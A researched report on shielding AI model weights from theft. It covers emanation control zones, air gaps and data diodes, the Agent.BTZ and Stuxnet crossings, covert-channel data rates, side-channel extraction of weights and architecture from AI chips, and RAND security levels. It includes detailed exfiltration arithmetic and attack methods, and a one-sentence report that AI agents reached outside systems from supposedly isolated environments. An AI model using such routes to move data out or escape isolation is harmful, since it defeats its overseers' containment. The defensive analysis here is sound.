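Suppose the boundary on one side of the hall is 120 metres from the servers. If the owner then sells a strip of land or loses a lease, a stranger could rent a building only 50 metres from them. The signal there would be 7.6 dB stronger than at the old boundary, or nearly six times as powerful. The same servers would now fall into the range where the Air Force table lists serious hazards. The manual requires a new review whenever the control zone shrinks.

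The owner needs another 6 dB of loss to restore the equivalent of 100 metres. By the manual's figures, adding a reinforced concrete wall would provide this, but adding a brick wall would not. If the new boundary were only 10 metres away, the owner would need 20 dB, which equals the manual's highest figure for reinforced concrete and leaves no margin. The remaining choices are a proper shield, servers with weaker emissions or buying back the land.

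Losing land also lets a spy reach any pipe or cable that crosses the lost strip. A thicker wall does not protect against this, so the owner has to add insulating sections and filters.

An owner can also lose effective control of an area without selling it. Under the Air Force manual, an area is part of the zone if the US government has the legal authority to find and remove a listener there, or if listening from it would not be practical. On a foreign base, US staff must be able to enter the area with no more than an hour's notice. The Japanese hospital where an officer saw a hidden antenna in 1962, well inside the 200-foot zone, would probably have failed this test.

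The second condition, that listening is impractical, is less reliable because it depends on guessing what a spy would risk. Under the manual, security staff imagine that they manage a trained expert with costly equipment, and judge whether they would send him to the place in question. They may include exposed ground outside the fence if a spy would fear discovery there. A new car park or office building could change that judgement without any action by the owner.

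The zone is also three-dimensional, so the floors above and below count. A company that rents one floor of a shared data centre may have strangers a few metres above it, so it would need shielding or equipment with weak electromagnetic emissions even if the campus fence is far away.

### PE-19 and the renewed questions in Congress

US civilian guidance leaves most of these decisions to the owner. Control PE-19 in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) catalogue of security measures, as reproduced in Open Security Architecture's *PE-19 Information Leakage*, is one sentence requiring the owner to protect a system from leakage through electromagnetic emanations. It covers intentional and unintentional leaks, and so includes covert channels, but does not mention sound or light.

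PE-19 gives no distance, attenuation figure or test. The choice of protection depends on how sensitive the system is and on the organisation's policies and risk tolerance. An optional addition, PE-19(1), calls for protection in line with national emissions policy. STIG Viewer's *TEMPEST Countermeasures* (2020), an item from a military security checklist, cites this addition and rates a failure to implement required countermeasures as medium severity. A private AI company's statement that it follows PE-19 means little unless the company also says what it built and how it tested it.

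Jaikaran and Benson examined federal policy as a whole in the CRS memo of January 27, 2026. Senator Ron Wyden had asked for a history of TEMPEST, an account of the government's response and current concerns, and a list of defences and legal powers. They found no information about a uniform federal policy on reducing the risk. The Defense and Energy Departments mention TEMPEST in their rules, but it is unclear how far they have put those rules into practice or check compliance. NIST's standard for cryptographic equipment mentioned TEMPEST in its 2001 version but not in its 2019 version. Jaikaran and Benson also found no federal law aimed at the problem across consumer goods.

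According to the memo, cloud computing brings protection as a side benefit, because many machines run at once and mask each other's signals, and because data centres are distant and hardened. The memo cites no measurements for this, and it does not hold for every site. In NSA's van test, one strong emitter stood out from dozens of weaker ones, and an AI cluster working on a single job may mask its own signals less well than a cloud data centre full of unrelated work.

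The memo also recommends encryption, so that a listener recovers only encrypted data. This works for storage and network links but not inside AI chips, which normally need readable weights. Homomorphic encryption, which allows calculation on encrypted data, would remove that need but, according to the memo, takes extra computing power.

On March 4, 2026, Wyden and Representative Shontel Brown asked GAO for a new investigation, in a letter published by the Office of Senator Ron Wyden (2026). They wrote that foreign adversaries could use these methods to steal important technology from US companies, and that published research had put the methods within reach of criminals and private investigators. The memo supports the second claim only in part, because it describes the skill needed for a real attack as uncertain.

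The letter asks GAO to assess how large the threat is, how well the government's defences work and what further information the government could release. It also asks what it would cost manufacturers to protect phones, computers and accessories, and whether the law should require them to do so. GAO last reviewed the subject in 1986 and does not appear to have published a reply to the letter.

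## 2008 to 2026: air gaps, and how much data can cross them

If a system is connected to the internet, a spy doesn't need an antenna to steal its data. Sending a 1-terabyte file of model weights would take a little over two hours at 1 gigabit per second, but centuries over most of the covert channels that researchers have made from emissions. Owners of valuable systems therefore restrict their network connections or remove them.

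### Degrees of isolation

A filtered network is the weakest form of isolation. A firewall checks each connection against rules and blocks whatever they don't allow. The two sides remain connected, so a mistaken rule or a flaw in the firewall's software can open a path, and an intruder may hide data inside permitted traffic. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in 2026 that their AI agents had reached outside systems from environments that staff believed were isolated. Those environments were filtered or misconfigured networks, not air gaps.

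A data diode is a stronger barrier because its hardware lets data pass in only one direction. With a full air gap, people have to carry data in both directions on disks or other media.

An air gap can isolate a single computer in a locked room or a network with thousands of users on several continents. The large network is much harder to protect because every user and every USB port is a possible way across the gap.

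### How a data diode enforces direction

A typical data diode is a single optical fibre with only a light source at the sending end and only a light detector at the receiving end. An intruder who takes over the computers on both sides still can't send data back through it, because software can't add the missing light source and detector. A firewall's hardware can carry traffic both ways, so it relies on software to block traffic.

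Most network software relies on the receiver to confirm each batch of data, and resends any batch that goes missing. A diode has no return path, so the receiver cannot send this confirmation. A computer on the sending side therefore confirms receipt itself and passes the data on in a one-way format, adding error-correcting data or sending everything several times.

For example, a 1-terabyte file fills about 670 million packets of 1,500 bytes. If the link loses one packet in a million, about 670 packets will be missing after one transmission. If the sender transmits the whole file twice and the losses are random, the chance that at least one packet is lost both times is less than one in a thousand. The receiver can check the file against a short mathematical fingerprint, but if the check fails, someone has to use a different route to request another transmission.

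The owner also has to choose which way the diode passes data. A power station may use an outward diode, which lets engineers elsewhere read its instruments but prevents them from sending commands. A facility that guards secrets needs an inward diode, so that software and data can enter but nothing can leave through it. Malware can also enter, because the diode controls the direction of the data and not its content.

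A facility that answers questions for outside users needs more than an inward diode, because the answers have to get out. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes buildings that run finished AI models behind data diodes and divide the system into strictly separate parts. A second diode for the answers restores two-way communication, but the owner can place a different check on each direction, and an intruder can't use the inward link to send data out.

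A diode also does not stop signals that go around it. The computers on either side need the same separation as other red and black equipment, and one ordinary cable connected in parallel would make the diode useless.

### What still has to cross

Even a fully air-gapped AI facility regularly needs training data and software updates from outside, though these only have to travel inwards. Training data is the largest item, at roughly 4 terabytes of text per trillion tokens (the word fragments that language models process). Software updates are smaller but riskier, because the computers inside will run them.

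Results have to leave the facility, whether they are a few pages of test scores or a complete set of weights for use in another building. A facility that regularly sends out weights needs an approved way to move very large files, and a thief could try to use the same route.

Maintenance moves equipment and data across an air gap in both directions. Technicians bring in laptops, spare parts and test equipment, and manufacturers may ask for fault records or the return of a broken component. A failed disk may still contain readable data, so the owner should destroy it on site instead of sending it back under warranty.

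These crossings are easier to control if they are rare. RAND's design limits connectivity and physical access, and uses fixed software to reduce the need for updates. RAND concedes that these constraints make the design unsuitable for general use, and recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. A laboratory that changes its software every week would find it much harder to work under these constraints.

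### Agent.BTZ, 2008

In October 2008 an NSA analyst noticed a program trying to contact its controller from inside SIPRNet, a US military network that the Defense and State Departments use for secret material. The program, later called Agent.BTZ, had also infected JWICS, which carries top-secret information to US officials around the world. Both networks were supposed to be separate from the public internet.

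The program spread on USB flash drives. A drive plugged into an infected computer picked up a copy and could infect the next computer it was used on. *Cyber-intruder sparks massive federal response* (Nakashima, 2011) draws on interviews with two dozen current and former officials and others with knowledge of the case. According to one likely explanation, a soldier, official or contractor in Afghanistan used a drive at an internet café and later plugged it into a classified machine. Investigators collected thousands of drives, many of them infected, but never identified the first infected drive.

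Lynn (2010), the US Deputy Secretary of Defense, traced the breach in *Defending a New Domain* to a flash drive in a military laptop at a base in the Middle East and blamed a foreign intelligence agency for the code. Some of Nakashima's sources had no doubt that the program was aimed at the Defense Department, while others thought Russian criminals might have written it to collect any records worth selling. Russia denied involvement.

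The sources also differ on how much harm Agent.BTZ did. Lynn called it the most significant breach of US military computers ever, but he said only that the program was ready to deliver secrets, not that it had delivered any. Officials told Nakashima that they had found no evidence that it ever reached its controller or gave documents to an enemy. One reason may be that the classified networks had only limited links to the internet, as Brookings' *Insiders Doubt 2008 Pentagon Hack Was Foreign Spy Attack* notes. The case therefore proves that malware can enter an air-gapped network by accident, but it doesn't prove that Agent.BTZ carried secrets out.

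In November 2008 the Defense Department banned flash drives worldwide. Many officers in the field objected because they relied on the drives to download combat images and share reports. The department lifted part of the ban after putting other protections in place. People are more likely to improvise a way across an air gap when they have no convenient, approved way to transfer files.

### Stuxnet, 2009 and 2010

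Stuxnet was a worm, a program that copies itself from computer to computer. It was most likely built to damage the motors of Iran's uranium-enrichment centrifuges. The centrifuges were at a guarded site with no direct internet connection, so the attackers got the worm in through outside companies.

The evidence comes from the worm's log of the name and network address of each computer it infected. *Stuxnet* (2014), by the security company Kaspersky, traced more than 2,000 copies of the worm back to five Iranian organisations. Most of these made or installed industrial control systems. The fifth was probably Kala Electric, the main manufacturer of the centrifuges, although Kaspersky could not rule out another company with a similar name.

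The worm probably did not enter the first company on a flash drive, because it infected a computer there only a few hours after its developers finished that version on June 22, 2009, leaving almost no time to deliver a drive. But once inside a supplier, Stuxnet could spread by USB drive, using a Windows flaw that let it run without any action by the user. An engineer visiting the plant could have unknowingly carried it across the air gap on an infected drive or laptop.

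Kaspersky believes this approach probably worked, but its logs don't show which person or device made the final crossing. The attackers also lost control of the worm. In 2010 it spread from one supplier to what was probably Iran's largest steelmaker, then to thousands of other systems, and eventually to hundreds of thousands of computers.

Sabotaging equipment behind an air gap, as Stuxnet did, is easier than stealing model weights, because the attacker only has to get a program in and doesn't have to get data out. Stuxnet also collected information about industrial control projects, but it could gather much of that at the suppliers, outside the gap. An AI facility also has suppliers, including the firms that maintain its cooling, power and servers, and those firms' equipment needs the same checks as the owner's.

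### What other attackers have used

The security company ESET (2021) compared all 17 known sets of malware built to attack air-gapped networks. All of them used USB drives to move data across the gap, and ESET found no actual or suspected use of radio, sound, light or similar covert channels. About half could only carry stolen data out, while the others could also bring in commands. More recently, hackers known as GoldenJackal used USB drives to steal information from European governments' air-gapped systems at least three times, according to TechRadar's *European government systems hit by air-gap malware attack*.

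ESET's survey could have missed attacks, because security companies discover most malware through reports their products send over the internet, and an isolated computer sends none. Several of the 17 sets had been active for years before anyone exposed them. A radio receiver in a neighbouring room would be even harder to discover.

The identity of the attackers is better evidence, because ESET classes them all as advanced persistent threats, skilled and patient groups that often work for states. They had the resources to develop exotic channels and evidently found flash drives good enough. ESET therefore advises owners to block the methods real attackers have used first, and only then to worry about theoretical ones. Owners can do this by disabling USB ports and allowing transfers only at a guarded station, where staff check the files and copy them to write-once discs.

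All 17 sets of tools attacked computers running Windows. Most AI servers run Linux, so the existing tools would probably not work on them, but a state that could write Stuxnet could presumably write a version for Linux.

### Covert channels in the laboratory

If the owner controls removable media well, an intruder inside may have to use physical signals to send data out. Researchers have measured many such covert channels, mostly on ordinary desktop computers. All of them need compromised software or hardware inside and a receiver nearby, so the rates below do not apply to passive eavesdropping.

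Radio is the fastest of the channels that use a computer's standard parts. In *BitJabber*, Zhan, Zhang and Koutsoukos sent 300,000 bits per second from a desktop computer to a nearby antenna, with less than 1% of the bits wrong. With the computer 50 centimetres behind a 15-centimetre concrete wall and the receiver in the next room, they sent 100,000 bits per second with an error rate below 0.5%. The signal was usable about 3 metres from a computer with a metal case, and more than 8 metres from one whose case had a glass panel. The sending program needed only an ordinary user's privileges.

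Data crosses more slowly over power cables. In *PowerHammer*, Guri, Zadov and colleagues (2018) reached 1,000 bits per second by tapping the computer's power cable, but only 10 bits per second at the building's main electrical panel. They used frequencies below 24 kilohertz, well under the range where US rules limit the interference a computer may put on its power line. A filter that meets the NSA's specification should weaken most of this band, but one that meets only the industry benchmark may let a large part of it through.

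In the same year, Guri, Zadov and colleagues (*ODINI*, 2018) used low-frequency magnetic fields to get data out of a Faraday cage. They report a maximum rate of 40 bits per second and a maximum distance of 100 to 150 centimetres, but do not state in their summary of results that they achieved both at once. The magnetic field falls with the cube of distance, so moving the receiver from 1 metre to 10 metres away weakens the signal by 60 dB. Even a modest control zone should therefore defeat this channel, unless someone has hidden the receiver inside it.

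Results like these depend heavily on the equipment. Zhan and colleagues rebuilt GSMem, an earlier radio channel whose inventors had reported 1,000 bits per second with an error rate of 0.087%. With a cheaper receiver in an ordinary office, the error rate at that speed was 4.7% next to the computer and 38% through the wall. If a fraction p of the bits arrive wrong at random, the share of the rate that can carry useful data is at most

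1 + p × log2(p) + (1 − p) × log2(1 − p)

For p = 0.38 this is about 0.04, so the channel could deliver only about 40 useful bits per second. With a different model of desktop computer, the error rate through the wall was 5.5%, which leaves about 690 useful bits per second. The rates for two similar office machines thus differed by a factor of more than 16. None of these figures necessarily holds for a rack of AI servers among thousands of others.

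Hidden hardware can send data much faster than standard parts can. MIRI's survey of the literature includes purpose-built ultrasonic devices that sent 800,000 bits per second through 0.7 metres of air. Another pair sent 17 million bits per second through more than 6 centimetres of steel, but the metal had to be clean and flat, with gel between it and each device. A spy would need an insider or a corrupt supplier to attach a device to each side of the wall.

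### How long a theft would take

The time to send a file is its size in bits divided by the rate. One terabyte is 8 trillion bits. The times in the table do not include the extra data needed to correct errors, and they apply to a channel that runs without interruption.

| Channel | Measured by | Bits per second | Time for 1 terabyte | Time for a 256-bit key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radio, antenna close by | Zhan and colleagues | 300,000 | 309 days | 0.9 milliseconds |
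| Radio, through 15 cm of concrete | Zhan and colleagues | 100,000 | 2.5 years | 2.6 milliseconds |
| Power, tap on the computer's own cable | Guri and colleagues | 1,000 | 254 years | 0.26 seconds |
| Magnetic field, through a Faraday cage | Guri and colleagues | 40 | 6,300 years | 6.4 seconds |
| Power, tap at the building's main panel | Guri and colleagues | 10 | 25,000 years | 26 seconds |

Low rates therefore protect large weights but not keys. Even the slowest channel in Zhan and colleagues' comparison, which uses heat to send 8 bits an hour between two adjacent computers, could deliver a key in 32 hours, but it would need more than 100 million years for the terabyte.

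Weights are less protected at the top of the table. A thief might accept a less accurate copy, with each number rounded from 16 bits to 4, which would cut the transfer time from 309 days to 77. The steel-wall devices in MIRI's survey could send the full terabyte in a little over five days, so an owner can count on low rates only after ruling out hidden transmitters.

A person carrying a drive moves data faster than any of these channels. Someone who takes an hour to carry a 1-terabyte drive out of the building averages 2.2 billion bits per second, more than 7,000 times the best radio result in the table. This helps explain why attackers have preferred removable media.

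### Limiting the outbound rate

The same arithmetic is a reason to limit the speed of legitimate connections. If all outgoing data has to pass through a device that can't exceed a fixed rate, the owner can calculate the minimum time anyone would need to steal the weights over the network. The simplest version is a one-way link whose transmitter runs at a fixed, slow speed. The hardware limit in the SL5 Standard is a cap of this general kind.

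A cap has an important advantage over a filter because it doesn't need to recognise stolen data. An intruder can encrypt the weights or disguise them as ordinary answers, but they still count towards the cap. If the device that enforces the cap is separate from the servers and has no remote controls, even an intruder who controls every server can't raise the limit.

The owner can calculate the cap from the time the weights need to remain secret:

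R = S / T

The highest permitted rate, R, is the size of the weights in bits, S, divided by the required time in seconds, T. Protecting 1 terabyte of weights for two years limits the rate to about 127,000 bits per second. A token of text takes up about 32 bits, so this allows roughly 4,000 tokens per second, or 80 simultaneous answers at 50 tokens per second each.

Such a limit would suit a research cluster or a small government service, but not a large commercial one. MIRI estimates that a pod of AI racks serving customers at full speed needs several gigabits per second. Even at 1 gigabit per second, a thief could send the terabyte out in a little over two hours, so a busy public service also needs other ways to detect or prevent the theft.

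The cap has to cover the total from all routes, including covert ones, because a rate that is acceptable for one cable may be too high for a building. MIRI counts 64 power cables for a group of eight AI racks. If a hidden transmitter got 10,000 bits per second past the filter on each cable, the total would be 640,000 bits per second, enough to send the terabyte in about 145 days. That rate assumes the signal is as strong as the noise. If it were 100 times stronger than the noise, the time would fall to about 22 days. These are theoretical limits that assume a transmitter on every cable.

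Accepting a small leak also makes shielding easier. When the signal is much weaker than the noise, the Shannon-Hartley formula simplifies to

C ≈ 1.44 × B × SNR

To keep the capacity of a 1-gigahertz-wide band below 1,000 bits per second, the signal must therefore be about 62 dB weaker than the noise. MIRI argues for tolerating a few thousand bits per second because blocking every bit would cost far more. That suits inspections, where a cheating owner loses if the inspectors catch him once. MIRI notes that a defender guarding a secret is in the opposite position, since a single mistake may be enough to lose it.

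Secrets that are small, or that a thief can make small, are the most vulnerable. At 5,000 bits per second, a page of 3,000 characters takes about five seconds to send. A 10-megabyte program that compresses to 2 megabytes takes less than an hour. Even a large model may have a small secret part. If a company has adapted a publicly available model and the changes fit into 100 megabytes, a thief can download the public version and steal only the changes, which would take less than two days.

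Adding more shielding is not a realistic way to protect keys. Stretching the theft of a 256-bit key to a year would mean cutting the channel's capacity from 5,000 bits per second to about 8 millionths of a bit per second, which requires another 88 dB. It is more practical to keep the key in a separate device that decrypts data without releasing the key, and to keep the encrypted files inside the facility too, so that someone who steals the key has no files to decrypt with it. The owner can also replace keys often, although a new key does not protect an encrypted file that someone has already copied. A research idea can't be replaced, so protecting it depends on limiting how many people and machines have access to it.

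## 2019 to 2026: what has been recovered from the emissions of AI chips

Researchers have also recovered information from AI chips through side channels, with no malicious software or hardware inside. They have extracted model weights, a model's architecture (the number, type and size of its layers), the number of tokens it generates and, in limited tests, the words it generates. The difficulty varies widely. Researchers can identify an architecture from a tenth of a second of signal captured a few metres away, while recovering a single weight has taken millions of measurements from 1 metre.

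### How repeated measurements reveal a weight

A neural network multiplies its inputs by its weights and adds up the products. The chip stores each running total in a register, a short row of memory cells, and every cell that flips between 0 and 1 uses a little energy and emits a weak pulse. An attacker who knows the input can calculate how many cells should flip for each possible value of a weight and check which value best predicts the measured signal.

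Suppose the register starts at zero and the weight is either 2 or 3. For the inputs 1, 5 and 7, a weight of 2 gives the products 2, 10 and 14, which contain one, two and three 1s in binary. A weight of 3 gives 3, 15 and 21, which contain two, four and three 1s. If the signal is strongest for the input 5, the weight is probably 3.

On a real chip, thousands of other cells flip at the same time, so three measurements prove nothing. The attacker records the signal many times (each recording is called a trace) and calculates the correlation coefficient, ρ, between the predicted and measured activity for each candidate. The number of traces, n, needed to separate the correct candidate from chance grows as

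n ∝ 1 / ρ²

Detecting a correlation of 0.01 therefore takes 100 times as many traces as detecting one of 0.1. When the noise is much stronger than the signal, ρ² is proportional to the signal-to-noise ratio, so every 10 dB of signal loss multiplies the number of traces needed by ten.

### Weights at close range

In *CSI Neural Network*, presented at a security conference in 2019, Batina, Bhasin and colleagues (2018) applied this kind of analysis to small networks on a microcontroller, a simple processor of the kind found in household devices. They recovered the number of layers and neurons, the mathematical functions between the layers, and the weights. Once they knew the network, they could recover an input from a single measurement.

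GPUs are harder targets because they perform many calculations at once. In *BarraCUDA*, Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues (2023) still extracted weights from Nvidia's Jetson Nano, a small computer for devices such as robots and cameras. The weights belonged to convolutional networks, which mostly process images. According to a survey by Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi (2025), *Securing Deep Learning Hardware*, the attack took about 15 million traces over 10 days. It also required physical access to the chip, knowledge of the architecture and the freedom to choose the inputs.

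That attack worked on the GPU's general-purpose cores. Large language models do most of their arithmetic on Tensor Cores, separate units built for multiplying matrices. In *Kraken*, published in March 2026, Horvath and colleagues extracted weights from these units for the first time. They attacked a Jetson Orin Nano, another small board, whose bare chip let them place a probe directly above the circuits.

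A GPU runs calculations in groups of 32 threads, and the threads in a group often multiply the same weight by different inputs at the same moment. The earlier attack predicted the activity of one thread and treated the rest as noise. *Kraken* instead added up the predicted activity of all the threads that used the same weight, which matched the measured signal much better. The chip also reuses each weight later, and combining several of these moments further reduced the number of traces needed.

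The method recovered all 288 weights in the first layer of a two-layer network. The paper gives both 100,000 and 300,000 as the average number of traces required. In one example that combined three moments, just over 10,000 were enough. Each weight was an 8-bit number, so the recovered weights totaled 288 bytes.

Choosing the inputs made the search much easier. Each result in a register depended on four weights, which together have about 4.3 billion possible combinations. By setting three of the four inputs to zero, the team could search for one weight at a time, with only 256 candidates for each. They expected an attack without chosen inputs to need more traces.

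### A graphics card through glass

*Kraken* also includes the only one of these experiments that looked for weights from a distance. The target was an unmodified RTX 4090, a powerful desktop graphics card, running Llama 3.2 1B, a freely available language model with about a billion weights. An antenna 100 centimetres from the chip, with glass in between, picked up the GPU's clock signal at about 2.6 GHz. The strength of this signal varied slightly with the data.

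The team collected 2 million traces, 500 for each of 4,000 known inputs, and averaged each set of 500. Each result in a register depended on eight weights. The team assumed they already knew seven and searched for the eighth among 5,106 plausible values. They did this for one weight in each of three matrices in the model's first layer. The correct value ranked first in one matrix, fifth in another and twelfth in the third, so the experiment identified one weight exactly and narrowed down the other two.

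Assuming that seven of the eight weights are known removes most of the difficulty. A real attacker would have to find all eight, and if the attack relied on earlier results, one mistake would spoil later predictions. The paper describes an alternative that treats the combined contribution of the other seven weights as a single unknown number. This leaves up to 2^44 (about 18 trillion) combinations to test for each weight, and the combined contribution must stay constant while the input to the target weight varies. An attacker can't easily arrange this in a language model, because the model converts each token into a fixed list of numbers.

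The team suggests that an adapted open model would be an easier target, because a thief would need only the changed weights. But they describe their far-field result as a proof of concept and write that exploiting the leak "is not yet practical". They also say that metal shielding would solve the far-field problem. Shielding would not stop someone who can place a probe on the chip.

### Architecture from several metres away

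A network's architecture is much easier to recover than its weights because each layer affects the chip's activity for far longer than a single weight does. Maia, Xiao and colleagues read the structure of networks from a GPU's magnetic field in *Can one hear the shape of a neural network?* (2021), but their sensor had to be within millimetres of the power cable.

*Peering Inside the Black-Box* (Xiao, Feng and colleagues, 2026) extended the range to 6 metres by using radio waves. When a GPU runs a layer of a neural network, it reads and writes memory in a pattern that depends on the layer's type and size, and this pattern changes the strength of the GPU's radio emissions. The team trained a neural network to infer the layers from the signal and tested it on five consumer GPUs running 260 networks that were not in its training data.

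At the default distance of 1 metre, the system correctly identified the layer type for 97.6% of the time steps in the signal, and it correctly identified 94.0% of the layers' settings. Recording the signal took 0.12 seconds on average. In a separate test on one GPU, accuracy for layer types was 86.7% at 5 metres but dropped to 42.3% at 7 metres. Walls made little difference, with 85.7% of the settings correct through concrete and 88.4% without a wall. In a preliminary test with a dish antenna, the attack worked from more than 10 metres away.

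The attacker gets the model's architecture but not its weights. When Xiao and colleagues trained four reconstructed image networks on the same data as the originals, the copies came within one percentage point of the originals' accuracy. A thief would still need similar data and the computing power to train a copy. But the architecture can itself be a valuable research secret, and knowing it is a first step towards extracting the weights.

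The attacker also has to train the method in advance, ideally on the same type of GPU as the target. Average accuracy in identifying layer types fell to 70.5% when the training and target GPUs came from different generations. Layers that do not appear in the training data are hard to recognise. Running other networks on the same GPU can mask the signal but slows the real work.

Counting tokens takes even less detail. A language model makes one pass through its layers for each token it generates, and the far-field recordings in *Kraken* showed these passes clearly. The passes took longer when the GPU handled more requests at once, though not proportionally. A listener could learn from this when a model is busy and how long its answers are, but not their content.

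### Words and prompts from a small computer

In October 2026, Alhalawani, Acar and colleagues recovered words from a language model's emissions (*Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs*). They ran a version of Llama 3.2 1B on a Raspberry Pi 5, a credit-card-sized computer, and placed a probe on the underside of the circuit board. The model ran on the computer's ordinary processor, not a GPU.

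They targeted the last step in generating a token. By then the model has condensed the text so far into a list of 2,048 numbers, called the hidden state, which it multiplies by a large table to score every token in its vocabulary. The team collected 120,750 traces of the model generating 50 known words, most of them medical or private terms, and trained an image-recognition network on pictures of the signal. Given a new trace, the network picked the correct word out of the 50 in 97.2% of cases.

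A real conversation contains many other words, so the team also trained a network to estimate the hidden state. Multiplying this estimate by the model's public table ranks all 128,256 tokens. For words not in the training recordings, the correct token was among the top 100 in 67% of cases but never first, which narrows down the topic but does not reveal the text.

From the estimated hidden state, another network reconstructed prompts that contained the right keyword in 88.7% of 1,024 tests. But every prompt told the model to say "hello" followed by the keyword, and the team took each measurement as the model generated that keyword. The attack therefore recovered a word from the model's current output and the general sense of a simple instruction, but didn't show that a listener could reconstruct a long, unfamiliar prompt.

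The laboratory conditions also made the attack easier, because Alhalawani and colleagues fixed the processor's clock speed and used an electronic trigger to line up the traces during collection. They acknowledge that a real attacker would face changing clock speeds and differences between recording sessions, and that GPUs may be harder to attack because they run faster and do more in parallel. The possible defences they list include shielding and performing the calculations in random order.

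### Work on data-centre chips

No public experiment appears to have recovered weights, architecture or prompts from the radio emissions of a data-centre accelerator. Recent attacks on such chips use software instead.

In *Energon* (2025), Chaudhuri, Shukla and colleagues studied an Nvidia A40, a data-centre GPU, using the power and temperature readings the chip gives its users. With only seven readings a second, they could distinguish families of language models with 95% accuracy and determine the number of layers and attention heads (parallel units that relate the words of a text to one another). Nvidia responded that owners should disable these readings in security-sensitive uses.

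Two papers from autumn 2026 describe attacks by one customer on another who shares their GPU. In *PAGE404*, the attacker's program estimated how many tokens a language model had processed, with an average error of 4.6. *SparLeak* describes a way to infer features of a prompt and reconstruct generated tokens. Shielding has no effect on either attack because the attacker's program runs on the same machine. An owner can prevent both by not sharing GPUs with outsiders.

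*Energon* still has some relevance to physical security. Power filters let through changes slow enough to show up in seven readings a second, so someone measuring the supply to a single server from outside the filter might see a similar pattern. Chaudhuri and colleagues did not test this.

The main results from emissions compare as follows.

| What was recovered | Source | Target | Distance | Measurements | What the attacker already had |
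|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights of convolutional networks | Horvath and colleagues | Jetson Nano | At the chip | About 15 million | Architecture, chosen inputs |
| All 288 weights in one layer | *Kraken* | Jetson Orin Nano | At the chip | 100,000 to 300,000 on average | Details of the network, chosen inputs |
| One weight exactly, two approximately | *Kraken* | RTX 4090 | 1 m, through glass | 2 million | Inputs, seven of every eight weights |
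| Architecture | Xiao and colleagues | Five consumer GPUs | Up to 6 m | One recording of about 0.12 seconds | Training data, ideally from the same type of GPU |
| Words from a list of 50 | Alhalawani and colleagues | Raspberry Pi 5 | At the chip | One per word, after training | About 1,700 training traces per word |

### Estimating the step to a real facility

The far-field test in *Kraken* is the best starting point for estimating the risk to weights in a data centre. Nobody has published such a test at the scale of a data centre, so all the figures that follow are estimates.

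Moving the antenna from 1 metre to 100 metres weakens the signal by 40 dB in free space. If the noise stays the same, the attacker needs 10,000 times as many traces, or 20 billion instead of 2 million. At the rate of the Jetson Nano attack, collecting them would take about 37 years. A busy accelerator repeats its calculations much more often, so a receiver that captured 1,000 useful traces a second would need about 230 days. Distance alone is therefore not a complete defence against a state willing to collect traces for months.

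Other chips add noise. Suppose a fraction b of the noise in the original test came from the receiver and the surroundings, and the rest from the GPU's own unrelated activity. If M similar GPUs run unrelated work at about the same distance from the antenna, the number of traces becomes roughly

n = n₁ × (a × b / g + M × (1 − b))

Here n₁ is the original 2 million, a is the factor by which distance weakens the signal's power, and g is the factor by which a better antenna strengthens it. The value of b is unknown, so it is assumed to be one half. For a pod of 1,152 GPUs at 100 metres, with the original antenna, the result is about 11 billion traces. This is a little over half the first estimate, because distance also weakens the noise from the GPUs.

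An antenna with 20 dB more gain reduces the total to about 1.3 billion. It can't reduce the total much further because it also strengthens the noise from neighbouring GPUs. At 2.6 GHz, a 1-metre dish has a beam about 8 degrees wide, which covers a patch about 14 metres across at a distance of 100 metres, enough to include many racks. A listener might still be able to separate some GPUs by small differences in their clock frequencies.

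Unknown inputs are probably a bigger obstacle than noise. The correlation method requires the attacker to know what the chip is multiplying by each weight. An attacker can send prompts to a public service, but the service combines them with other customers' requests and may send them to any of thousands of GPUs. The leakage tests in *Kraken* used whole batches of copies of the same input. In a closed research facility, an attacker may not know any inputs. During training, the weights also change at every step, so the attacker can't average millions of measurements of the same value.

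A proprietary model would also be harder to extract. Llama's weights are public, including the table that turns words into numbers, so the team could calculate the inputs to its first layer. With a secret model, an attacker would have to recover that table too, then work through every later layer using earlier results that may contain errors. Together, these obstacles make it very unlikely that anyone could use the published methods to extract a complete frontier model from outside the fence.

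Architecture and patterns of activity are more exposed. Extending the 6-metre range of Xiao and colleagues to 100 metres would require about 24 dB more gain, which a large dish might provide. Unrelated work on neighbouring GPUs would hide much of the pattern. But if 1,152 GPUs ran the same layers in step, their combined signal could be up to about 31 dB stronger than one GPU's, enough to offset the extra distance. Many large models are split so that different GPUs process different layers at the same time, which would blur the pattern. Xiao and colleagues left systems with several GPUs to future work.

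A metal shield changes these estimates far more than distance does. Even at 1 metre, a shield that weakened the signal by 60 dB would raise the *Kraken* requirement from 2 million traces to 2 trillion, which would take about 63 years to record at 1,000 traces a second. A full 100 dB would raise the recording time to more than 600,000 years. The 2.6 GHz signal in that experiment and the 5 GHz signal that Xiao and colleagues used are both well within the frequency range that NSA's room specification covers.

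A receiver hidden inside the facility avoids both the distance and the shield. A spy could plant one in a rack or under a raised floor, perhaps with the help of a maintenance worker or supplier. The spy still wouldn't know the chips' inputs, and the recordings would include noise from neighbouring chips. A shielded room would also block the receiver's radio link to the outside, so someone would have to collect the recordings or find another way to send them out. A spy with enough access to a server to place a probe directly on a chip might find it easier to steal a disk. Placing the probe would also normally mean removing the chip's cooling hardware, which could make the chip overheat and shut down.

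## 2024 to 2026: the first AI facility standards to cover emanations

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) sets out five levels of protection for AI models and covers emanations only at the top two. Each level corresponds to the strongest kind of attacker that a system can probably keep out. RAND's researchers drew up the measures after interviewing 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at companies that build the most capable models.

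| Level | Attackers it should stop | Selected measures on isolation, emanations and physical access |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | The ordinary security of a cloud provider's data centre |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | Guards, and a log of visitors |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Routine searches for intruders and unauthorised devices |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state agencies | Isolated weight storage, protection against the simplest TEMPEST attacks, a hardware limit on output |
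| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, advanced measures against side channels, supervised access for everyone |

RAND offers these lists as information for security teams, and calls them "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime".

RAND gives injected noise and time delays as examples of advanced measures against side channels. A metal shield is stronger, because an eavesdropper can average out noise by collecting more recordings. SL5 also requires protection equivalent to that used for top-secret compartmented intelligence. This would normally mean a SCIF, but SCIF rules alone do not guarantee any level of radio shielding.

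The experts disagreed more about side channels than about ordinary hacking. According to RAND, many people think a full set of weights is too large to leak this way. RAND included the threat mainly because a listener could steal a key instead.

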